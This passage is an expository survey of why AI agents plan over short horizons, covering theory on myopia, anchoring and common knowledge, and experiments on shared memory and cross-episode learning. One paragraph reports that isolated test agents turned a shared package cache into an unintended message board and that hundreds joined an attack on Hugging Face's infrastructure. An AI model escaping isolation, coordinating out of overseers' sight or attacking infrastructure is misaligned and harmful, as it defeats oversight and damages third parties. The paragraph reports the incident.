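The loss grows with distance because a plan that depends on what others will do in ten steps also depends on what they will then expect of one another, and so on. Angeletos and Lian proved that the response, relative to the common-knowledge case, falls steadily as the horizon T lengthens. If every signal contains some private noise, however little, this relative response falls towards zero. Angeletos and Lian applied the result to a central bank's promise about future interest rates in a standard model of the economy. If each person thinks there is a 25% chance that any other person has missed the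 announcement, a promise about rates five years ahead loses about 90% of its effect.

### An equivalent economy with full information

Angeletos and Huo combine these doubts with continual learning about a drifting fundamental. An agent now has to forecast what others will learn later, and what they will then expect others to learn. The patterns of these beliefs get more complicated at every level, but the average action follows a simple rule:

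aₜ = q × aₜ₋₁ + (1 − q/ρ) × a*ₜ.

The number q lies between 0 and ρ and controls both how weak the first response to a shock is and how slowly the rest follows. If others do not matter (s = 0), q equals q₀ = ρ(1 − g), the weight that a single agent puts on its previous estimate. Otherwise q is larger. Their appendix, Angeletos and Huo, in *Online Appendix for Myopia and Anchoring*, contains an equation that determines it:

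ρ(1 − (d − s)q)(q − q₀)(1 − qq₀) = sq²(ρ − q₀)(1 − ρq₀).

The main theorem is that an observer of demand and average behaviour could not tell this economy from one in which all agents know current demand and follow

aₜ = φξₜ + F × d × Eₜ[aₜ₊₁] + B × aₜ₋₁,

with F below 1 and B above 0. F measures the myopia, because it reduces the weight on the future, and B measures the anchoring. The two coefficients follow from q:

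F = (dρ² − q) / (d(ρ² − q²)), B = ρ²q(1 − dq) / (ρ² − q²).

Without noise, q is zero, so F is 1 and B is 0. Angeletos and Huo proved that more noise lowers F and raises B. A higher strategic weight has the same effect, even if the noise and d don't change.

The table applies these formulas to the mug example with d = 0.99. The percentages compare the average response to a shock with the full-information response at the same date.

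| Strategic weight s | On the day of the shock | Five days later | Ten days later | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 79% | 94% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.495 | 12% | 54% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| just under 0.99 | 7% | 36% | 56% | −0.30 | 1.04 |

The gap between actual and full-information behaviour halves in about 1.9 days when others do not matter, and in about 3.9 days when s is near its maximum. The gap narrows partly because the shock itself fades. As a share of the full-information response, it takes 2.7 and 9.3 days to halve, respectively.

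The negative F in the last row shows a limit of the comparison with impatience. Once s passes about 0.58 in this example, the informed agents in the equivalent economy would have to do less today when they expect more activity tomorrow, which no discount factor can produce. The formula still describes the group's behaviour correctly, but "slow to respond" fits that behaviour better than "impatient".

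Prices in the real economy respond about as slowly as the theory implies. Angeletos and Huo used surveys of professional forecasters to estimate the noise in beliefs about inflation, and obtained F = 0.52 and B = 0.43. In the resulting model, inflation's initial response to higher costs is about 60% smaller than under full information, and the response peaks after five quarters instead of immediately. Most of the delay comes from firms' beliefs about other firms' prices, and little from their beliefs about costs. Professional forecasters can look up every past inflation figure, so missing records can hardly explain why their average forecast adjusts slowly. However, the estimate uses forecasters' beliefs as a proxy for those of the firms that set prices, and real adjustment costs or habits could cause some of the delay.

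### Anchoring needs a memory

In Angeletos and Lian's main model, agents are myopic but not anchored. The group's response is too small by a fixed proportion, and yesterday's behaviour does not affect today's. As Angeletos and Huo point out, anchoring arises only when agents learn over time, because a learner's next estimate depends partly on its previous one.

An AI agent that starts each day with an empty context has no old signals to anchor on. Suppose such an agent knows the long-run pattern of demand from its training and sees only today's orders. It gives today's orders a weight of 0.37, and its error variance is 3.32 every day. With a complete log, its error variance falls to 2.06, but the weight on today's orders also falls, to 0.23.

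If demand jumps from average to four orders a day above average, the forgetful agent's estimate rises on average by 1.5 orders on the first day. The estimate of the agent with the log rises by only 0.9, because the log shows weeks of ordinary demand and a single good day could be chance. By the second day, the agent with the log has the estimate closer to true demand. Five days after the jump, true demand is 2.4 orders above average, and the agent with the log estimates 1.9 while the forgetful agent estimates 0.9.

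Giving an agent a memory can make it more accurate and introduce anchoring at the same time. A developer would see a clear improvement in average forecast error but a worse reaction on the day something changes. The agent with the log is not making a mistake, since a gain of 0.23 minimizes its average error. It responds slowly to a real change because it is usually right to ignore noise.

This is only a partial answer to the case for accumulated evidence, because memory did lengthen the agent's view, from 37% to 61% of the true deviation. Most of that gain came within five days. In a drifting world, the ratio of drift to noise limits how much memory can add, however large the archive is.

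### Reducing the noise

Someone who expects horizons to lengthen can reply that the noise isn't fixed. If nine independent readings a day replace one, with the agent's memory unchanged, the noise variance falls from 9 to 1 and the error variance levels off at 0.60 instead of 2.06. The first response to a shock rises from 23% to 60% when others do not matter, and from 7% to 48% when s is near its maximum.

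More frequent observation also helps, though less than it would with a fixed fact. If the agent checks demand four times a day instead of once, with the same noise in each reading, demand drifts less between readings and the agent's error variance settles at 1.26, a 39% reduction. For a fixed fact, four times as many readings would eventually cut the error variance by three quarters. Each check may also take up working time.

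The agent must also know that its readings have improved. In an extension where agents misjudge how noisy their readings are, Angeletos and Huo show that average behaviour depends only on the noise agents perceive, not on the actual noise. A shop agent that gets a better demand feed but still treats it as unreliable will respond as slowly as before. Overconfident agents will respond faster, but they will disagree more because each follows the errors in its own readings.

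Shared signals also help. Angeletos and Huo hold the total amount of information fixed and make some of the private information public. If s is zero, this doesn't change the group's response to a shock. If s is near its maximum, making half of the information public raises the first response in the mug example from 7% to 17%. Making all of it public raises the response to 23%, the same as when others don't matter. The agents are then no longer uncertain about one another, but they are just as uncertain about demand. They also share any errors in the public signal, which can lead them all to overstock on the same day.

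"Public" here means that the signal is common knowledge. Angeletos and Lian note that news can appear in every paper without being common knowledge, since readers may doubt that others noticed it or understood it the same way. When Angeletos and Huo added a public signal to their model of inflation and refitted it to the same surveys, the distortions were larger. The forecasters' errors were too predictable for much of their information to have been common knowledge, so matching them required noisier private information in the model. Whether a log shared by AI agents would come closer to common knowledge is a separate question.

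### Which deployments drift

Drift preserves the friction only where the agent also observes the changing facts with noise. A codebase changes every day, but a coding agent can open the current version of a file and read it without error. Here the best gain is 1, and the agent should drop its old notes on the file once it has looked. The plans of the people and agents editing the same code are much harder to observe. Similarly, a shop agent can look up today's wholesale price, but it has to infer demand and can only guess what its rivals will charge next week.

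Other agents may be the least stable part of the environment. They learn, and their developers replace the models they run on, so a long record of how a negotiating partner behaved may describe a system that no longer exists. Theorems, completed accounts and the rules of a fixed file format, however, don't change. The argument that horizons lengthen with evidence applies fully to tasks that depend mainly on such facts.

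Users' circumstances change, and the changes are hard to observe because people rarely announce that an old fact about them no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios on over 100 everyday topics in which later evidence undermines something an agent remembers about its user. It tests whether the agent notices that the belief is out of date, rejects a question that assumes it, and changes its behaviour without being asked. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. They also had trouble recognizing that one change should cancel related memories. For example, a user who moves to another city probably also needs a new gym, dentist and route to work.

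A single gain can't handle such cases. *RegimeCouncil* (2026), a paper on conflicts in agents' memories, notes that standard methods for changing environments discount old observations along a single stream, whereas an agent's memory holds many facts that change on different schedules. Pooling evidence about these facts speeds up recovery when they change in clusters but causes interference when they change separately. The best policy for the user who moved is to doubt everything tied to the old address at once and keep trusting the rest, such as a record of a nut allergy.

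Jumps like this also differ from the gradual drift in the mug example, because an agent that detects a jump can discard its old estimate instead of correcting a fifth of the error each day. Angeletos and Huo find that myopia and anchoring persist under much more general patterns of change and more flexible ways of receiving information, though the exact equivalence no longer holds. But if agents can recognize a change immediately and without noise, little of either distortion remains.

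Present-day models do not always use an update, even when it is noiseless. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two open models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. When the latest answer appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete answer replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors across the two models, the model gave the obsolete answer.

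An ideal agent would have scored 100% in both conditions, since the numbering made clear which statement was current. The failure is therefore worse than the anchoring in Angeletos and Huo's theory, which is the best possible response to noise. Besides the old record, knowledge from training may also have led the models to give obsolete answers, since those answers often matched real-world facts and the updates contradicted them. Both models are also small, and the larger one did far better.

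Retrieving more text did not solve the problem. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the amount of retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the latest statement was present every time. Searching by relevance does not remove obsolete records either. *PACMI* (2026) notes that a memory can be out of date and still closely match the query. Deleting such memories would lose information, because the old record may be the only evidence of when something changed. An agent therefore needs to keep the history and mark which part still holds.

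### From many small agents to a few AI agents

Angeletos and Huo's model has infinitely many agents, each too small to affect the average. Their private errors cancel out, so the group's response to a shock is smooth. In a team of three coding agents, one agent's misreading can change the outcome, and each agent can influence what the others do next. For such a team, the model's formulas describe at best the average over many similar episodes.

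When there are only a few agents, they may also have fewer doubts about one another. Angeletos and Huo consider an economy of separate markets in which each firm knows everything about its own market but not about the others. Both distortions shrink as the number of competitors per market falls, because more of the interaction is then among firms that understand each other. The result only requires agents to share more information with close rivals than with distant ones. Three agents working from the same project files would probably meet this condition, whereas a thousand shop agents with different owners would not.

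Copies of one model share blind spots, so their errors do not cancel out as private noise does. Like noise in a public signal, shared errors leave less disagreement but move the whole group in the wrong direction. But the copies gain the full benefit of a public signal only if each can rely on the others having seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion.

Angeletos and Huo describe the theory's agents as statisticians who need only forecast others' behaviour correctly on average, without consciously thinking about others' beliefs. A language model that has learned how its counterparts usually respond could do this without reasoning about beliefs at all. But it would also have to weigh new evidence about as well as a good statistician, and the experiment with obsolete facts gives reason to doubt that weaker models do.

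The equivalence result also depends on the sign of the interaction, since it assumes that agents want to do more when they expect others to do more. Shop agents competing for a limited supply of cheap mugs are in the opposite position, since each should order less if the others are about to push up the price. Angeletos and Lian note that doubts about others weaken offsetting effects of this kind too. The shops would then overreact to good news about demand, because each underestimates how many others will place the same order.

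When agents gain from acting together, tests of single agents can miss much of how slowly a group responds. Angeletos and Huo extend their model with shocks that each affect only one agent. An agent's response to such a shock depends on its own uncertainty, not on its doubts about other agents. With the numbers from the mug example, an agent's first response to a change in its own customers' demand would be 23% of the full-information response, whatever the value of s. The group's first response to an equally noisy change in the whole market could be as low as 7%.

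## Whether shared records remove doubts about other agents

Ten shop agents with different owners are each considering a promotion that pays off next year only if most of them take part. Each keeps a private file on how such promotions have gone. Even if the files are good enough for every agent to judge the promotion correctly, each may hold back because it doesn't know what the other nine files contain. A log that all ten can read might remove this doubt, but so might long private files.

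A public record has a clear advantage when there are only a few observations. Suppose one report on the promotion gives a weight w of 0.8. Each level of belief about others multiplies the weight by w again, so a fifth-order belief reflects only 0.8⁵ = 0.33 of the news. If each agent has ten private reports, w rises to 0.976 and a fifth-order belief reflects 0.88 of the news. If all the agents see the same ten reports, and know that they do, each can work out what the others have concluded, so beliefs of every order reflect 0.976 of the news.

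With d still at 0.99 and the strategic weight at 0.5, Angeletos and Lian's formula gives a horizon of nine steps for one private report, 45 for ten and 89 for a hundred. Public reports give the full 100 steps from the start, although the group responds to only 80% of the news after the first report. Private files therefore close most of the gap in horizon with public ones, as long as all hundred reports describe the same promotion.

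### Many observations of a fixed fact

Noisy evidence never makes agents certain, so economists use an approximation to common knowledge called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief when every agent gives it a probability of at least p, every agent gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Cripps, Ely and colleagues proved in *Common Learning* (2008) that private records are enough to reach common p-belief. If each agent would learn the fact from its own signals alone, the fact eventually becomes common p-belief for any p below 1. The proof assumes that the fact never changes, each agent's signals come from a finite set, and signals from different periods are independent. Signals that different agents receive in the same period can be correlated in any way.

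Doubt does not build up along the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, because an agent's best guess about the others' evidence is less extreme than its own evidence. *Common Identification and Common Learning* (Cripps, 2024) gives an example in which each of two agents sees a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and their signals match three times out of four. If one agent has seen 60% zeros, it expects the other to have seen 55%. It would expect 50% if the signals were independent, and 60% if they always matched. An agent whose own records look typical of the true state therefore expects the other's records to look at least as typical. So when everyone's records are typical, everyone believes that everyone's records are typical, and this supports every higher level of belief at once.

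Approximate common knowledge also arrives quickly. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Learning Efficiency of Multiagent Information Structures*, found that it comes at the rate at which uncertainty about the fact itself disappears, because uncertainty about others' beliefs vanishes faster. After t observations, the probability that the agents still lack it falls roughly as e^(−λt). The rate λ depends only on the worst-informed agent, and measures how easily that agent can distinguish the true state from the one it most resembles. If a signal has two possible values and is right with probability q, then

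λ = −ln(2√(q(1−q))).

Reducing the probability of failure to 1% takes about nine observations at q = 0.9, 53 at q = 0.7 and 226 at q = 0.6. These counts ignore constant factors, which depend on the agents' initial beliefs and on p and can matter a good deal when the counts are this small. If nine agents have q = 0.7 and one has q = 0.6, the team needs about 226 observations, because it has to wait for the slowest learner.

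The formula doesn't include the correlation between agents' signals, although with few observations it can matter as much as accuracy. Frick and colleagues describe two firms that each choose one of two projects, where an investment pays off only if both firms choose the project that will succeed. After a single observation, the cost of investing can determine whether the firms do better with more accurate signals or more strongly correlated ones. After enough observations, they always do better with more accurate signals.

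A developer whose agents have long records of a fixed fact should therefore improve the least-informed agent's evidence, and need not put much effort into telling agents what the others have seen. A shared log does both. If ten agents each make one independent observation a day with q = 0.7 and pool them, they reach 53 observations in under six days instead of almost eight weeks. Nearly all of this gain comes from the extra evidence about the fact, not from the log being public.

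Even perfect common knowledge of the facts doesn't guarantee cooperation. Frick and colleagues' results on agents' performance apply only to games in which the best joint outcome is stable once everyone knows the facts. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. In the investment game, it is also stable for neither firm to invest. Ten shop agents could all know that the promotion would be profitable, know that the others know it, and still stay out because each expects the rest to.

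### Where private records never suffice

Despite these theorems, beliefs about others always lag in Angeletos and Huo's economy because demand there keeps changing. In the mug example, the error variance with a complete log levelled off at 2.06, which an agent would reach with only 2.7 observations if demand stayed fixed. So however long its log, an agent facing drifting demand never knows more than it would from a few observations of fixed demand, and the distinction between private and public records matters most in that range. At 2.7 observations, w is 0.61, and by the simple rule for a fixed fact, a fifth-order belief would absorb only 8% of the news.

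Frick and colleagues also analysed signals with bell-curve noise, the kind in Angeletos and Huo's model, and found that common learning about a fixed fact is still as fast as individual learning, so the noise does not cause the lag. A public record thus helps temporarily with facts that stay fixed, but keeps helping with facts that drift. After a sudden change, such as a supplier changing hands, the agents must collect observations again, and the public record regains its early advantage.

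Private records can also permanently fail to remove agents' doubts about each other if their evidence about a fixed fact is complementary. Cripps studied agents that cannot tell some states apart however much they observe. Suppose that a supplier is one of four types, A, B, C or D. The first agent's records can't separate A from B, the second agent's can't separate A from C, and each agent's records separate every other pair. If the supplier is of type B, both agents eventually know that it is not C. But the first agent still thinks it may be A, and if it were A, the second agent would be unable to rule out C. Cripps proved that in such cases the agents commonly learn only what these chains of doubt leave certain, which here is that the supplier is not D. A plan that is safe with B and ruinous with C would therefore remain risky, even though both agents know that the supplier is not C.

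Pooling the two sets of records would identify the supplier's type exactly. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) call a fact like this "distributed knowledge", meaning that someone with all the agents' information would know it even if no single agent does. The agents have to communicate to turn distributed knowledge into common knowledge, however much private memory each one has.

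### Messages that may not arrive

Agents without a common log can send each other messages, but an unreliable channel creates further doubts. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the standard example, adapted here to shops. Two shop agents can place a joint order. Both gain if the offer is genuine and both order. An agent that orders alone, or orders when the offer is a sham, loses more than it stood to gain. Only the first agent finds out whether the offer is genuine. If it is, the first agent's software emails the second, whose software confirms automatically. The first agent's software then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

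On average, about a hundred messages get through, yet two rational agents will never place the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the unfavourable state a probability of 0.51. Starting from that probability of a sham, a second agent that has received nothing raises it to 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or 99%, and doesn't order. If the first agent has sent one message and received no reply, either its message was lost, with probability 0.01, or the message arrived and the confirmation was lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first case is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, so the first agent thinks the second has probably heard nothing and won't order, and it doesn't order either. The same calculation applies to a second agent waiting for a reply to its first confirmation, and to every later stage.

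A more reliable email system would not solve the problem. If messages go missing with probability ε, the chance that the agent's own last message was the lost one is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half for any ε above zero. The problem comes from the open-ended exchange of confirmations. Steiner and Stewart (2010), in *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning*, note that if the number of messages has a fixed limit, beliefs approach common knowledge as the loss rate approaches zero. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that the failure can persist when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. A company with several overlapping team channels and no channel for everyone would be in a similar position.

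Halpern and Moses proved more generally that if messages may fail to arrive, or may take arbitrarily long, sending them can't make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become so anyway. Guaranteed delivery isn't enough if the delay is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or exactly one second later, and nobody can tell which. Each additional level of "I know that you know" then takes another second, so the agents never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels. But if the agents share a clock and the message includes the time it was sent, its contents become common knowledge as soon as the longest possible delay has passed.

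Exact common knowledge is necessary only when agents must act at the same instant with no risk of a mismatch. Halpern and Moses point out that many tasks need less, such as a high probability that the others will act, or a guarantee that they will act within a certain interval. Ten shops planning a promotion for next spring can commit an hour apart without causing a problem. Approximate common knowledge is therefore the more relevant standard for an agent's horizon, but careless communication can destroy that too.

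Steiner and Stewart study two agents who would commonly learn a fact if they never communicated. One knows it from the start, and the other discovers it at a random time. Suppose the second agent sends a single undated message, "I know it too", which takes one or two days to arrive with equal probability. The recipient can't rule out that the sender learned the fact only the day before. The sender can't rule out that the message took two days and so made the discovery look more recent than it was. Each doubt leads to another, until the chain reaches the possibility that the sender still doesn't know the fact. The agents therefore never reach approximate common knowledge, even though the message is certain to arrive.

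Common learning fails here only if messages travel quickly compared with how fast the sender learns. If they are slow, a recipient that has heard nothing for a long time assumes the sender has learned and the message is late. Dating the messages restores common learning if there are finitely many and none are lost, because the recipient can then work out what the sender must by now believe about the delivery.

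### What a log needs in order to work

A shared log should avoid most of these difficulties because agents don't have to send it to one another. Halpern and Moses consider processors whose knowledge is based on the contents of one common memory. Anything one of these processors knows is immediately common knowledge among them. This assumes that every processor reads the whole memory, and that all of them know this about one another.

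Present-day agents usually don't read their logs that way. With retrieval, agents that make different queries get different extracts. If the log holds ten reports on the promotion and each of ten agents retrieves a different one, every agent has one private signal. The fifth-order belief then absorbs 0.33 of the news, although the ten reports together contain enough for 0.976. The problem may be worse when a plan needs every agent. If each of the other nine agents has an independent 90% chance of having retrieved a particular entry, the chance that all nine have it is 39%.

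Placing the same entry in every agent's context isn't enough either, because the entry need not become common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show why this matters with a puzzle. Two children each have a muddy forehead and can see the other's but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. At first neither can. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have known the answer immediately, so both can prove it when the father asks again. If he had told each child the same thing in private, neither could ever have worked it out.

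For a team of agents, the equivalent of the public announcement is probably a dated notice that the software inserts into every agent's context, stating that every agent has received it. The agents must also have good reason to trust that statement. Developers could add read receipts to the log, but each receipt adds only one more level of knowledge, and under Rubinstein's conditions, agents that demand a receipt for every receipt would be no better off.

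Developers have been moving towards shared records for more ordinary reasons. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, recounts how early teams of agents kept separate memories and exchanged messages, which led to duplicated work and fragmented context. Later designs gave the whole team a common store, but this led to clutter and conflicts when several agents wrote at once. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds further failures, including unresolved contradictions, entries with no traceable origin, and the spread of outdated entries. All of these problems bring back doubts about other agents. If two versions of a supplier's terms are circulating, an agent that has the current one can't be sure which version its partner is acting on.

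### Experiments with shared and private stores

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues compared shared and private stores directly in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026). In each run, four copies of one model received short arithmetic tasks and a store for intermediate results, which the prompt described as the agent's own. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. For example, one could calculate the digit sum of 861298 (34) and the other that of 659838 (39), and both had to submit the product, 1,326. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two researchers each built the environment separately and ran 50 trials per condition.

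With a shared store, both GPT-6 Astra agents submitted the right answer in 49 trials in one version and 47 in the other. With private stores and identical prompts, they never did. That failure follows from the design, because neither agent had any other way to get its partner's number. The result confirms that the shared store carried the information, but it doesn't show that private memory fails when each agent could learn the fact alone. The task is an extreme case of complementary evidence, like the example of two agents who can identify a supplier only by pooling their records.

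Sharing the store was not enough, because an agent could use an entry only if it checked the store after the entry was written. Removing the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt reduced the number of trials in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry from 50 to 1 in both versions. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in one version and 97 in the other looked again after their partner had written something. Without it, none did, and many also stopped recording their own results.

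Other models failed at an earlier stage. Claude Sonnet 5 agents with half of the problem wrote something down in only about ten of the 50 trials, so their partners usually had nothing to find. The model could use records that already existed, succeeding in 48 trials in one version and all 50 in the other when the researchers put both intermediate results into the store beforehand.

The agents managed all this with hardly any beliefs about one another. GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 trials whether it was shared or private, as you would expect of an agent taking notes for itself. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the reasoning of 381 agents that held half of a problem and had read another agent's entry, and found that only 21 mentioned any other party. An agent can take a number from a log without wondering who wrote it, but to decide whether to join next year's promotion, it needs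 to know what the others will do. The experiment didn't test whether a shared store helps with that.

Agents can also discover one another through a shared record. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated, noticed traces of other agents in a shared cache of software packages. They turned the cache into a message board, creating a public record that the designers had not intended. About 1,200 agents used it within a week, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

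*PiSAs* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether teams of agents keep information within the setting it belongs to. It compares teams with no memory, private memory, shared memory and both kinds together. Private notes replace the original material in an agent's context, whereas shared notes are added to it. Any difference in the behaviour of agents with shared memory could therefore come only from having more text to work from. The memory lasts for only one run, so the benchmark can't show what agents learn about one another over many episodes.

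Neither experiment measures horizons. To measure them, researchers would have to vary the delay before a joint payoff and see whether agents with a shared record keep investing at delays where agents with private records stop. *AIM* (2026), a paper on a memory system for teams with several users, reports that no existing benchmark even tests whether agents' memories stay synchronized across sessions.

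## How fast present-day agents learn from one episode to the next

During 2026, several research groups measured how much agents improve when they carry records from one episode to the next, counting points, completed tasks and correct answers. None measured a horizon, and an agent can improve on all of these measures without looking further ahead. The results are still relevant because an information-driven short horizon can lengthen only as fast as the agent learns.

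A rising score doesn't prove that memory is helping, since later episodes may be easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with its accumulated records and once with those records wiped, and subtracting the second score from the first.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Learn2Play Bench*, using 20 text games they wrote. The rules are new or go against common sense, so a model can't recall them from training. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents play each game for five episodes, or ten for the five hardest games, and their weights never change. Ten of the games are identical in every episode, while the other ten keep their rules but change the characters, objects or layout each time.

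Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible score in 14 of the games. The learning gain is the average score in the last episodes minus the average in the first, using two episodes at each end of a short game and three at each end of a long one. The learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores from all episodes, in points per episode. The gain understates very fast learning. An agent that improved by 20 points after one episode and then stayed level would have a gain of only 10 points in a five-episode game and 6.7 in a ten-episode game.

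The table gives the learning gain for three models with six kinds of memory.

| What the agent carries between episodes | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Raw transcripts of earlier episodes | +11.4 | +16.9 | +5.9 |
| Lessons it wrote after each episode (Reflexion) | +11.6 | +14.8 | +3.6 |
| A bank of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | +12.3 | +8.3 | −0.4 |
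| A guiding prompt and program, revised each time (EvoTest) | +9.4 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| Workflows from successful episodes only (AWM) | +0.7 | +4.8 | −2.9 |

Agents without memory did not improve. Agents with transcripts gained more than agents whose memory was wiped, by 16.5 points for Opus 5, 16.6 for Kimi K3 and 6.0 for GPT-5 Mini, a much weaker model. That is a large effect for five or ten episodes.

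Li and colleagues conclude that raw records can support more learning than summaries, because the original evidence is still available when the agent needs to revise what it inferred. Their results for Kimi K3 fit that conclusion. With Opus 5, however, three methods scored within a point of each other, and scores typically vary by two to five points when a trial is repeated. AWM's poor results are easier to interpret, since it discards every failed episode, and failures also contain evidence about the rules. With raw transcripts, Opus 5 used about 3.5 million tokens per episode at an estimated cost of $3.09, compared with $0.80 without memory.

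Agents learned even faster inside full coding programs, where the model could decide when to reread earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. In OpenCode, an open-source coding program, Opus 5 gained 21.3 points and Qwen 3.8 Max gained 25.2, the most of the eleven models tested there. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score and gained 23.0 points. Opus 5 did better in Anthropic's own program, Claude Code, where it gained 27.1 points and peaked at 81.8. These programs differ from the simpler set-ups in much more than memory, so the difference in results can't all be due to memory.

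Li and colleagues also had 21 to 30 college students play each game. The best student in each game had an average peak score of 84.3, slightly above Claude Code's. But this compares the best of more than 20 people with an agent's average over three trials. The average peak across all students was 43.6, lower than that of every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

The top three students in each game explored more than the agents. In games that repeated exactly, the students' action sequences in consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for agents running Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and the agents did so 22% of the time. The agents' figures include runs with wiped memory, and an agent that can't remember what it tried is likely to repeat it.

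### New surroundings and delayed payoffs

Li and colleagues tested whether agents still benefit from what they learned when a game's surroundings change. In the ten games whose surroundings can vary, they compared how fast scores rose over ten episodes with and without the variation. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per episode when the surroundings stayed the same and 2.2 when they changed. Opus 5's gain fell only from 4.1 to 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 Max's rose slightly.

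Judging from the game logs, some agents may lose so much because they don't store lessons that carry over to later episodes. In Poisoner, the player must work out a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts. In one run, GPT-5 Mini saved a note to serve the dish at the same menu position every time, although the menu kept changing. In another game, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk predict what the boss likes. When it met new bosses in episode ten, it used those clues and got the highest possible score, 137. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and got 67. In terms of Khetarpal and colleagues' model, the tasks' underlying similarity was the same for both agents, but only Opus 5 had stored the part that carries over.

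Haunted Inn comes closer to testing how far ahead an agent looks. The player assigns guests to eight rooms under hidden taboos, such as one where placing an actor next to a scholar haunts both rooms. In one run, Opus 5 had correctly written down this taboo and one other, but it considered only the current guest. It gave each guest the first suitable room and had no safe room left for the last actor. Afterwards it noted that it needed to hold some rooms back, and it did so in the next episode.

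So a record of the failure improved the agent's planning, even though the rules it needed were already in its notes. Its score rose from 100 to 115 out of 200, but the guest list had also changed, so the new way of allocating rooms is better evidence of improved planning than the score. Later guest lists could also be easier. Opus 5 still gained 12.5 points over five episodes of this game with its memory wiped, compared with 45.0 when it kept raw transcripts.

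In another game, DreamGarden, the player tends an ecosystem for 18 turns. An action called Throb does little at first but starts a chain of growth whose benefit comes two turns later. Seven of the nine models whose logs Li and colleagues examined worked out this delayed effect in at least one trial, but only four also found a high-scoring sequence of moves that opens with Throb. Some of these discoveries may have come after the scored episodes, and others may be missing from the brief logs. A two-turn delay is very short by business standards.

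### When the evidence stops coming

An agent with perfect records can still stop learning if it stops trying new things. In GemForge, players combine ingredients into more valuable gems, and the best possible score is 791. One Opus 5 agent using EvoTest tried to fuse two gems and got slag. Its next prompts included a rule never to fuse higher-tier gems, which ruled out combinations it had never tried. Its scores were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. More episodes would not have helped, because each would have confirmed what the agent already knew.

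In OpenCode, Opus 5 plateaued at a higher level after a similar mistake. It concluded from one failed fusion that third-tier gems never combine, and it kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. Both agents had accurate information but lacked evidence about the alternatives, and their own conclusions kept them from collecting it.

In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) followed this process over a longer stretch of play in Outer Wilds, a video game set in a small solar system whose sun explodes after 22 minutes. Everything then resets except what the player has learned. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol played eight of these loops, adding records to a knowledge base that survived each reset. After each loop, it answered 164 questions about the game's world and cited the moments in its play that supported each answer.

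The share of correct answers rose from 14.6% after the first loop to 26.8% after the eighth. The agent found nine "rumour facts" (short entries in the ship's log about places it had heard of), all in the first three loops. It had reached 44 places by then and reached only 13 more in the next five loops. Its knowledge base kept growing, from 618 records to 1,046.

Part of the later progress came from old evidence. Of the 21 answers that were newly correct after the third loop, 12 cited only earlier loops. An agent can therefore keep gaining knowledge for a while after discovery slows, by making better use of what it has already seen, but its old recordings contain a limited number of answers.

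Yu and Tian do not know why the agent stopped finding rumours. It may have planned badly, the software that turned its instructions into movements may have failed, or 22 minutes may have been too short. They also did not tell the agent that reading and talking to characters provide information. The agent was still visiting new places, so it had not stopped exploring altogether. Each condition had only one run, and the model may have known some answers from training. Two automated judges found that the agent's own evidence supported only 26 to 30 of its final 44 correct answers.

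After eight loops, the agent could not answer any of the ten questions about how to do something, such as how to get past an electrical barrier that blocks the way to a planet's core. It knew far more about who people were and where they were. An agent could add facts of that kind for a long time without getting better at planning a long journey.

### Learning across a week's work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on office and technical work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each consisting of five assignments in the same job. In one task, a chip team uses an old processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then needs that list for testing, a security review and a notice to customers, so good notes from the first assignment are still useful several assignments later.

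Agents work through 120 tasks in a fixed order and must pass each one to unlock the next. To pass, an agent must meet every requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items. The agent keeps its notes and saved skills between tasks, while the model's weights stay frozen. In one trial, it gets a single attempt at each task. In the other, an agent that fails gets a hint naming the category of requirement it missed and may try once more.

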